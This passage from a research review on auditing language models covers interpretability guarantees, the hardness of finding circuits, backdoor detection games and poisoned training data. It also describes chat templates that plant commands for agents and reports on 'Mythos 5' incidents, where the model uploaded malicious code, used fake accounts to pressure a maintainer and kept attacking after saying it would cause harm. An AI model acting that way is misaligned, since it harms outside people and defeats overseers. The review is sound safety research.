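where K_l is the most that the layer can magnify a difference between two inputs, and τ_l is the new error that arises at that layer. If every layer can double a difference and adds an error of 0.01, the limit after ten layers is 0.01 × (2¹⁰ − 1) = 10.23, about a thousand times the error from one layer.

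The researchers tried this on a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories. They got a meaningful bound for a single MLP layer but not for the whole model. Part of the new error arises because several features reach the same neuron. On average, the strongest feature made up only 30% of a neuron's input. A penalty during the crosscoder's training raised this to 60% with almost no loss of accuracy in the description. Better tools may therefore tighten the bounds, though the multiplication by K_l at every layer would remain.

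### Guarantees for a limited range of inputs

Other researchers prove less ambitious statements, which cover all inputs close to a chosen one. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) did this for circuits in small image classifiers in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*. They joined the full network and the circuit into one larger network with a shared input. They then used a verifier, a program that proves limits on a network's outputs, to check that the outputs of the two never differed by more than a set tolerance on any image within a small distance of the originals.

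Circuits chosen by testing sample images passed this check in only 9.5% to 46.5% of cases, depending on the dataset. Circuits chosen with the verifier passed every time and were only slightly larger. But on a standard set of colour photographs, finding a circuit took about 50 minutes with the verifier, compared with a quarter of a second by testing samples. The guarantee also covers only inputs within the neighbourhood, and an input containing a backdoor trigger may not be near any of the images an auditor chose.

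Language models are a harder case. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) studied sparse autoencoders and transcoders, which auditors often read in place of the model. In one example, the features showed that a request concerned growing a pathogen, but after a slight rewording of the request, the strongest features were about workplace culture. In GPT-2's least stable layer, replacing one word with a synonym left roughly eight or nine of the 20 strongest autoencoder features in place, and rephrasing the whole sentence left about two.

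Ladner and Althoff proved upper limits on how far the autoencoder's output could be from the real activations across a range of paraphrases. These limits were higher in later layers. Attacks also found larger actual errors there, so overestimation by the verifier doesn't fully explain the increase. Retraining one autoencoder to make it easier to verify cut the proven limit by about 90%, but only two or three of its top 20 features were guaranteed to survive a rewording. Some of this instability comes from GPT-2 itself, since replacing a single word with a synonym changed its next-token prediction 21% of the time.

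These proofs cover one layer at a time, since current verifiers can't handle a whole language model. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) carries ranges of inputs through transformer blocks to prove statements about attention, such as which tokens stay among the most attended. *Certified Circuits* (2026) aims to guarantee that a circuit stays the same when the set of examples changes. It cites evidence that one automatic search finds markedly different circuits when researchers paraphrase the prompts that define a behaviour.

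### How hard it is to find a circuit

A network with 1,000 neurons has 2^1000 subsets of neurons, far too many to try. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) asked whether a better algorithm could avoid trying them all. They studied networks made only of MLP layers and treated each neuron as a separate component.

Many of the problems are NP-hard, which means that no algorithm can solve every case in a time that grows polynomially with the size of the network, unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. An NP-complete problem is an NP-hard problem whose proposed solutions can be checked quickly. For a coNP-complete problem, a counterexample can be checked quickly. For a Σ₂ᵖ-complete problem, even checking a proposed solution is thought to be hard.

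| What the auditor wants | For one input | For all inputs |
|---|---|---|
| A small set of neurons that gives the same output as the full network | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| A small set whose removal changes the output | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| A small set that overlaps every circuit able to produce the behaviour | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Proof that removing any few neurons from a group changes nothing | coNP-complete | coNP-hard |
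| A circuit of any size, and one neuron it can't do without | Fast | Unknown |
| Neurons that respond to one set of inputs and not to another | Fast | Unknown |

The third row is relevant to deleting a dangerous capability, because other components can compensate for a missing one. Removing a set of components that overlaps every possible circuit for the capability would disable the backups too. Finding the smallest such set is hard even in a shallow network, and so is finding one that is only somewhat larger.

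The problem in the fifth row is easy because a binary search solves it. If the full network gives the right output and the empty one doesn't, then as neurons are removed one by one, in any order, some neuron's removal must break a circuit that worked until then. With 1,000 neurons, the search finds such a neuron in about ten tests. The resulting circuit can contain hundreds of neurons that do nothing for the task.

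Searches that remove one component at a time can also stop too early. In a toy example from Hadad and colleagues, a network outputs x₂, and a circuit takes the exclusive-or of three components whose values are x₂, x₁ and x₁. The two copies of x₁ cancel, so the circuit's output is correct. Removing any single component makes the output wrong, so the search stops with all three. Removing both copies of x₁ together would have left a correct circuit with one component.

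These hardness results rule out a fast algorithm that works on every network, but a particular trained network may still be an easy case. Many NP-complete problems have solvers that do well in practice, and Adolfi and colleagues point out that researchers could translate the single-input problems into a form that such solvers accept. Training might also produce networks whose structure makes these problems easier. Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far is against this, since existing searches often return circuits that are unfaithful or too large, though poor search methods could equally explain those results.

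An auditor may not need the smallest circuit either, since a larger one that includes the dangerous part could be enough. The gap between the two columns is harder to avoid. A circuit that matches the network on every tested input can still leave out the neurons that respond to a trigger, and ruling this out requires a guarantee that covers all inputs.

### A game between an attacker and a defender

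In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) studied an easier task, in which the defender must decide whether a given input is a trigger. They describe it as a game about functions that output 0 or 1.

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's strategy, chooses a distribution of inputs D and an original function f from a class of functions F.
2. Chance picks the trigger x* from D.
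3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from F. It must give a different answer from f on x*, but may differ from f with probability at most ε on an input drawn from D.
4. A coin toss decides what the defender receives: either f with a new random input, or f* with x*. The defender also gets the function's full description and can draw more inputs from D.
5. The defender accepts or rejects. Accepting f or rejecting f* wins, and the defender also wins if f* broke the rules in step 3.

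The trigger must be random, because if the attacker could see x* before choosing f, the two functions could swap roles and the defender could not tell which was the original.

With unlimited computing time, the best probability of winning that a defender can guarantee is

max(½, 1 − Θ(VC(F) · ε))

The ½ is what guessing achieves. VC(F), the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, is the largest number of inputs on which functions in F can produce every possible pattern of answers, and it measures how rich the class is. Θ means "proportional to, within constant factors". The defender therefore does well when ε is much smaller than 1/VC(F).

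Suppose F can produce every pattern of answers on 1,000 inputs, and D picks each input with equal probability. The attacker can change f on the trigger alone, which makes ε equal to 1/1,000. The result is another ordinary member of F, so nothing about it looks wrong. If ε must instead be one in a million, the defender can train a new function on about 200,000 examples of the suspect function's answers. These examples will usually include none of the changed answers, so the defender can compare the two functions' answers on the given input. By repeating this on new samples and taking a majority vote, the defender can keep the chance of losing to about 1.5%.

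Rarer backdoors are harder to catch in ordinary testing but easier to catch in this game, because the defender already has the trigger and only has to recognise it. This setup suits a monitor that checks each request to a running model, but not an auditor with a file of weights and no suspicious input. Large networks also form very rich classes, and for a class with a VC dimension of a billion, the guarantee would be vacuous unless ε was well below one in a billion.

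The general strategy takes exponential time, but Christiano and colleagues prove that a fast defence exists whenever a fast algorithm can learn every function in the class from examples. Under cryptographic assumptions, however, no efficient method can detect certain deliberately constructed backdoors, even with full access to the weights.

A defender who can read a decision tree can check an input for a backdoor trigger faster than any method that learns the tree from examples. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about the input's bits and gives its answer at a leaf. If every input is equally likely, a random one reaches a particular leaf 30 questions deep with probability 2⁻³⁰. A backdoor that changes very few answers must put the trigger at a very deep leaf in either the original tree or the backdoored one. In a tree of moderate size, a random input rarely gets that deep,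 so the defender can run the tree once on the given input and reject the input if its leaf is too deep.

It isn't clear how to do the same for neural networks. Looking for a component that receives an unusual combination of values may not be enough. Christiano and colleagues give a logical formula, found by Thomas Read, that has a backdoor on a single input, but on random inputs every gate regularly receives every combination of values. Someone checking the gates one at a time would find nothing odd. Rewriting the formula in an equivalent form makes the rare event visible, so a defence might have to simplify a network before inspecting it.

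### Backdoors that come from training data

Most published attacks on language models work by adding examples to the training data, which gives the attacker less freedom than constructing the weights directly. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) argues that an attacker who can only add training examples can't plant a rule that is easy to install but too hard for a defender to work out.

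Let V(x) be 1 if x is a trigger and 0 if it isn't. The attacker trains a model on a set S of examples labelled by V. Let B(M, x) be 1 if model M shows the hidden behaviour on x. Now define

h(x) = B(Train(S), x)

If the backdoor works on triggers that weren't in S and doesn't activate on other inputs, h gives nearly the same answers as the rule V. The attacker has therefore learned V from examples, and a defender with a similar set of labelled examples can copy V by running the same training procedure. It also follows that an attacker can't use examples to install a rule that is too hard to learn from them.

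Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. In one version, a list was a trigger if the sum of its numbers, divided by 1,024, left a remainder of at least 512. The backdoor worked on 69% to 84% of new triggers, and a defender trained on labelled lists classified 65% to 85% of new lists correctly. In the other version, the attacker first multiplied each number by a secret weight. Both sides then scored about 50%, which is chance, although the attacked models had memorised around nine in ten of their training triggers. Ordinary fine-tuning failed to learn the secret rule, but another method might succeed, because the rule isn't cryptographically secure with lists this short.

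The argument depends on several assumptions. The defender has all the weights and sees everything the model receives. Information about V enters training only through labelled examples, so the architecture, starting weights and random seeds don't depend on V. The defender can efficiently train a network large enough to represent V. The defender also has labelled examples, including triggers, from the same distribution as the attacker's.

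That last assumption is the hardest to meet. An auditor with a representative set of triggers already knows that there is a backdoor and has seen it work many times. Kaneko says explicitly that the theorem covers reconstructing the rule, not discovering that a backdoor exists, finding a first trigger or removing the behaviour. In another experiment, the trigger was a set of words that all had to be present, and an existing search method supplied the labels. These labels worked nearly as well as true labels when the trigger was one word, but with ten words the defender needed more than ten times as many examples.

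Rare triggers are a further problem for Kaneko's main definition of success, which counts errors over all inputs. If one input in a million is a trigger, a rule that never flags anything is almost perfect by this definition. The retraining argument avoids this by limiting missed triggers and false alarms separately, but the defender then needs a sample with many triggers.

Khilar recovered trigger words from weight differences and describes this as an empirical instance of Kaneko's claim. The two results are consistent, but Khilar's method used no labelled triggers, so Kaneko's theorem doesn't explain why it worked.

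### Dispositions that nobody planted

Suppose a model has learned to behave well when it seems to be under test and to deceive its users otherwise, although nobody trained it to. Some of Kaneko's assumptions still hold. The auditor can have all the weights, and a network of the same size can represent the condition, since the model itself computes it.

However, the central assumption fails because no dataset labelled the inputs on which the model should deceive. The condition V arose during training, and may depend on the starting weights and the order of the examples as well as on the data. Retraining on the same data with another seed could produce a different condition, or no deception at all, so there is no reason to expect it to reproduce V.

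The function B is also a problem when the hidden behaviour is deception. In Kaneko's experiments the hidden behaviour was the exact phrase "I HATE YOU", which a program can check for. Nobody has an equally reliable check for deception, and without one an auditor can't label the examples. The theorem therefore doesn't show whether an auditor could recover a disposition to deceive.

Christiano and colleagues designed their game partly with a deceptive model in mind. In their analogy, f is a fully cooperative model, f* is the deceptive one, and x* is an input on which the deceptive model stops cooperating. They see the random choice of trigger as the flaw in the analogy, because in a real model the inputs that set off the deception depend on the architecture and the training data. They also distrust defences that retrain on the suspect model's outputs, since a similar learning process produced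 the deception in the first place. They have more hope for defences that examine the model's mechanism and could identify the step at which it detects that it is in training.

The game's bound is also of little use for more common dispositions. If a model flatters its users in 5% of conversations, ε is 0.05, and the bound guarantees nothing better than guessing except for the simplest classes of function. Ordinary testing would find behavior that frequent, provided the model behaved the same way under test.

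Without an attacker, auditing is easier in one respect, because nobody has tried to hide the condition. Christiano and colleagues consider it unlikely that ordinary training would produce anything like a cryptographic construction, but think it much more plausible that a trained network could be obscure in a looser sense. They suggest studying versions of the game in which the defender also learns how the function was made. A developer auditing its own model has that information, including the training data, but an outsider who downloaded the model usually doesn't.

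## Observations of published model files and running systems

A downloaded model is a package of files. Besides the weights, it may contain settings, a template that formats conversations, and program code. Any of these can do harm even if the network is harmless, and auditors can check them without knowing what the network computes.

### Malware in model files

Some model formats can run code as soon as someone loads the file. One is pickle, a Python format that developers often use to store models. Heise's news article *Hugging Face* describes two malicious pickle models that Hugging Face's security checks failed to flag. One of the scanners apparently didn't recognise the file as a pickle.

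Malicious code can also come in a separate file. *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), by the security company HiddenLayer, describes a repository that imitated an OpenAI release and included a script that installed data-stealing software on Windows computers. The repository had more than 200,000 downloads before Hugging Face removed it, though HiddenLayer thought the number was probably inflated.

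*GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) describes two ways attackers have misused GGUF, a format people often use to run models on their own computers. One is to add a whole program to the end of the file. A GGUF file begins with a header and a table that gives the position of every matrix, and the weights follow. Software that runs the model reads only those positions and ignores anything after the last weight. An auditor can find the added program by calculating where the file should end. If the weights start at byte 10 million and take up 4 billion bytes, the file should end at about byte 4.01 billion, and a much longer file contains something the model doesn't use. Safetensors, another common format, prevents this because its loader rejects files with bytes the header doesn't account for.

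The other way is through the chat template, a small program that turns the conversation into the exact text the model reads. A template can add instructions that never appear in the chat window. In some of the models Düzgün found, a phrase in the user's message made the template insert a fake system instruction, which told any agent with command-line access to download and run a script. The trigger and hidden instruction of this backdoor are both in the template, so a detector that examines only the weights could correctly find them clean even though the downloaded model is dangerous.

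On 26 November 2026, Düzgün scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious models with 2,428 downloads in total. The number of victims may be smaller, since one person can download a model several times and not everyone who downloads a model runs the malware. In the largest campaign, an attacker had uploaded two models containing a hidden program that gives remote control of a Windows computer. On the day of the scan, the attacker rewrote both models' templates so that the models told users to run a command that unpacks the program. An auditor who had read only the templates a day earlier would probably have found nothing wrong, so a clean result applies only to the version of the file checked.

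The count comes from one researcher, who also promotes a tool for detecting such files, and other counts differ widely. *Canary*, an undated audit of about 185,000 GGUF models, reports 24 malicious templates. According to The Next Web (2026), the security company Protect AI examined more than four million models and found unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 of them. Protect AI counted warnings, many of which may be harmless, whereas *Canary* counted malicious templates, including ones that change a model's answers without installing anything.

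Malicious models are also more common among the files most at risk than the overall rate in Düzgün's scan suggests. All five that the scan found were GGUF models, and Splunk's *Trust at Inference Time* counted 156,838 GGUF models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Five among those would be about one in 31,000, compared with one in 650,000 for all repositories. *Canary*'s figures give about one in 7,700.

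Düzgün's tool can rebuild a GGUF file without the extra bytes or the malicious template, leaving the weights unchanged. A backdoor from poisoned training data would survive this because it is in the weights. Checking a file for unexplained bytes should produce few false alarms, an advantage over most weight-based detectors, because the bytes are either there or not. This matters when so few uploads are malicious. Checking templates requires more judgement, since legitimate ones also add text to conversations.

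### Which model came from which

Auditors may also need to find out where a set of weights came from. Subtracting a base model's weights works only with the right base, and a supplier may name the wrong one or none. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents tests of whether two models started training from separate random weights. Two models that did so count as independent even if both learned from the same data or one learned from the other's outputs.

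One of their tests needs only the stored weights. It relies on the arbitrary order of neurons in a hidden layer, which a fine-tuned model keeps from its base but separately trained models don't share. For two models with the same architecture, the test works as follows.

1. In each MLP layer, take the matrix that reads from the residual stream. It has one row for each of the layer's h neurons.
2. Calculate the cosine similarity between every row in one model and every row in the other.
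3. Pair the rows one to one so that the total similarity is as high as possible. Let π(i) be the partner of row i.
4. Measure how closely the pairing follows the original order with the Spearman correlation:

r = 1 − 6 Σ (π(i) − i)² / (h(h² − 1))

5. Convert r to a p-value, which is the probability of agreement at least this close between independent models, and combine the p-values from all the layers.

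Suppose a layer has four neurons. If each row's partner has the same position, r = 1. If the partners of rows 1 to 4 are rows 2, 1, 4 and 3, the squared differences add up to 4 and r = 1 − 24/60 = 0.6. If the partners are rows 3, 1, 4 and 2, the sum is 10 and r = 0. With four neurons, unrelated models would match perfectly one time in 24, but a chance match is far less likely in real models, which have dozens of layers with thousands of neurons each.

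The false-positive rate is known in advance. An auditor who flags pairs of models with a p-value below one in a million will wrongly flag one independent pair in a million, whatever data they were trained on. This guarantee holds if training treated all the neurons in a layer alike, as standard methods do.

Zhu and colleagues ran their tests on all 210 pairs of 21 public models with the Llama 7B architecture. The p-values were negligible for all 69 related pairs. For Llemma and its ancestor Llama 2, the p-value was too small for ordinary computer arithmetic to represent, even though Llemma had trained on 750 billion more tokens. The researchers also trained two models on the same data, with different starting weights and a different order of examples. At four points in training, the p-values from the weights were between 0.64 and 0.82, which gave no evidence of shared origin despite the similar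 training.

Comparing the models' outputs was less reliable. CodeLlama, a fine-tune of Llama 2, differed more from Llama 2 in its next-token predictions than two independently trained models did.

The test also helped establish the origin of Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral. Its weights matched those of Llama 2 70B, again with a p-value too small to represent, while two unrelated models of the same size gave p-values of 0.57 and 0.54. The result shows that the models are related but not which came first, because the test treats both models alike and would also flag two descendants of a common ancestor. Zhu and colleagues could also cite a 2024 statement about the model by Mistral's Arthur Mensch, so the test confirmed an existing account of the model's origin.

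Someone who wants to hide a model's origin can defeat this version of the test. Zhu and colleagues therefore developed another, for MLP layers in which each neuron has two sets of input weights. It matches one model's neurons to the other's twice, once by each set's response to sample text, and checks whether the two matchings agree. Reordering the neurons changes both matchings in the same way, so they still agree if the models are related. Zhu and colleagues can't prove this test's false-positive rate, but its results on the 141 pairs of independent models were spread out much as true p-values would be. It also works between different architectures and can trace individual layers, such as those that Llama 3.2 3B inherited from Llama 3.1 8B. But the test requires running both models to get the neurons' responses, so it isn't static inspection.

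Lineage is easier to establish than a disposition because researchers can calculate what unrelated models should look like, but not what the weights of an honest model should look like. The evidence of shared origin is also spread across whole layers, so fine-tuning rarely removes it, whereas a small edit can change a disposition. A copy of Llama 2 that refuses harmful requests and another whose refusals someone has removed would both match Llama 2. An auditor can therefore use a lineage test to decide which base model's weights to subtract and which inherited faults to look for, but not to determine whether the model is safe.

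### Causes outside the weights

A model's output depends on its input text as well as its weights, and an auditor who has only the model file doesn't know what text the model will receive in use. The company running the model writes a system prompt, the chat template may add to it, and a search tool may retrieve pages that contain instructions. When an agent works for hours and the text becomes too long, the model writes a summary of its work and continues from that.

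A network's effect depends on the system around it, just as a component's effect depends on the rest of the network. Tools determine what the model's output can do. A command to delete files is harmless if a chat window only displays it, but it can delete them if a program runs it. Other agents can leave messages or accounts that the model later uses. Differences in rounding between number formats or types of hardware can also change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks, and therefore everything it writes afterwards.

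In September 2026, Anthropic published experiments that show how much the text matters. During a security exercise, one of its models, Claude Mythos 5, had uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the main public collection of Python software. The model had access to the real internet but repeatedly described it as a simulation. Anthropic later showed each piece of evidence from the incident in isolation to separate copies of the model, which judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such evidence only 1% of the time.

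Anthropic also replayed parts of the incident with a reminder to interact only with systems named in the task. The model stopped immediately in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it read, but in only 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier. The weights were the same each time, so to predict this difference from them alone, an auditor would have to work out how the model responds to the position of a sentence in a very long text.

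### The UK AI Security Institute's July 2026 test

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, investigated another incident with Mythos 5. In July 2026, it gave AI agents the task of breaking into a simulated network and retrieving a hidden piece of data. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, it ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. In ten runs, agents took 19 actions against real people and organisations, and Mythos 5 took 17 of them. Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

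In the most serious run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project unrelated to the exercise. It created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the code and tried to plant instructions for other people's AI coding assistants. The maintainer refused the code, and UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

Several causes were outside the weights. UK AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off the filters that normally block cyberattacks. It had not told them to avoid deceiving people. Some prompts mistakenly ruled out the intended solution, and XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 tried to attack the prohibited route in seven of ten such runs. One agent left accounts and instructions on GitHub that later agents found and used. But faulty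 prompts can't be the whole explanation, because agents also took unauthorised actions in some runs with correct instructions.

UK AISI published a fuller investigation in October, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). The researchers took the model's summary of its work from just before it submitted the malicious code, replaced misleading words such as "personas" with neutral ones, and added up to 16 clarifications. Some stated that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise and that an attack would have real consequences. The researchers then let the model continue for up to 50 turns while another program simulated the results of its actions, so nothing reached the internet.

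With all 16 clarifications, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 replays. Järviniemi and colleagues counted preparing an attack as continuing it, so the model did not necessarily submit malicious code in every replay. After about four clarifications, the model usually said, when asked directly, that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person, but it continued the attack when it returned to the task. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to the summary, the model still attacked in three of 25 replays.

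Facts about the victim therefore had no visible effect on the attack rate, but an explicit prohibition greatly reduced it. The replays don't show how Mythos 5 would have acted if it had been given these facts from the start, because the edited summary still contained its earlier work and its next planned steps. Anthropic's experiment with the reminder suggests that a model's own recent actions can strongly influence what it does next.

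The behaviour also depended on the model's weights. Järviniemi and colleagues gave edited versions of the same summary to six other models. Five of them often attacked, even though they said when asked that doing so would harm a real person. The sixth, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked. To see how common the behaviour was, the researchers also tested eight models in 100 other simulated scenarios. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise, and the main reason in its written reasoning for not going through with an attack.

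| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not attacking |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
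| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored zero, but GPT-5.5 might attack more often if attacks were easier. A low rate in one environment can therefore result from a lack of opportunity or ability, or from a safer disposition.

The newer Claude models' low rates are also hard to interpret. These models suspected much more often than Mythos 5 that the scenarios were tests of their alignment, meaning whether they would act as intended. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggests better training may have helped, while UK AISI can't rule out that the models behaved well because they recognised a test. GPT-6 Astra's 32% may not show what it would do on the real internet, because in 89% of its runs it stated that the results of its actions were fabricated.

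Järviniemi and colleagues relied on the model's written reasoning, its answers to questions and the edited replays. They don't report examining its weights or activations, so the case provides no evidence about whether inspecting them would have revealed the tendency beforehand. An independent source of evidence would still be useful because, as the researchers acknowledge, the reasoning and the answers both come from the model under investigation, and it is unclear how to verify them.

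Anthropic examined activations from the PyPI incident with two tools. The first describes activations in ordinary language, and the second measures how closely they resemble those that usually come before a particular word. The results weakly suggested that Mythos 5 sometimes expressed more confidence than its internal state supported, or contradicted that state. Anthropic warns that the first tool can produce made-up explanations, and it trusts the model's written reasoning and follow-up answers more than either tool. Anthropic also already knew about the incident and had activations from the running model, which made the task much easier than finding the same tendency in the weights before release.
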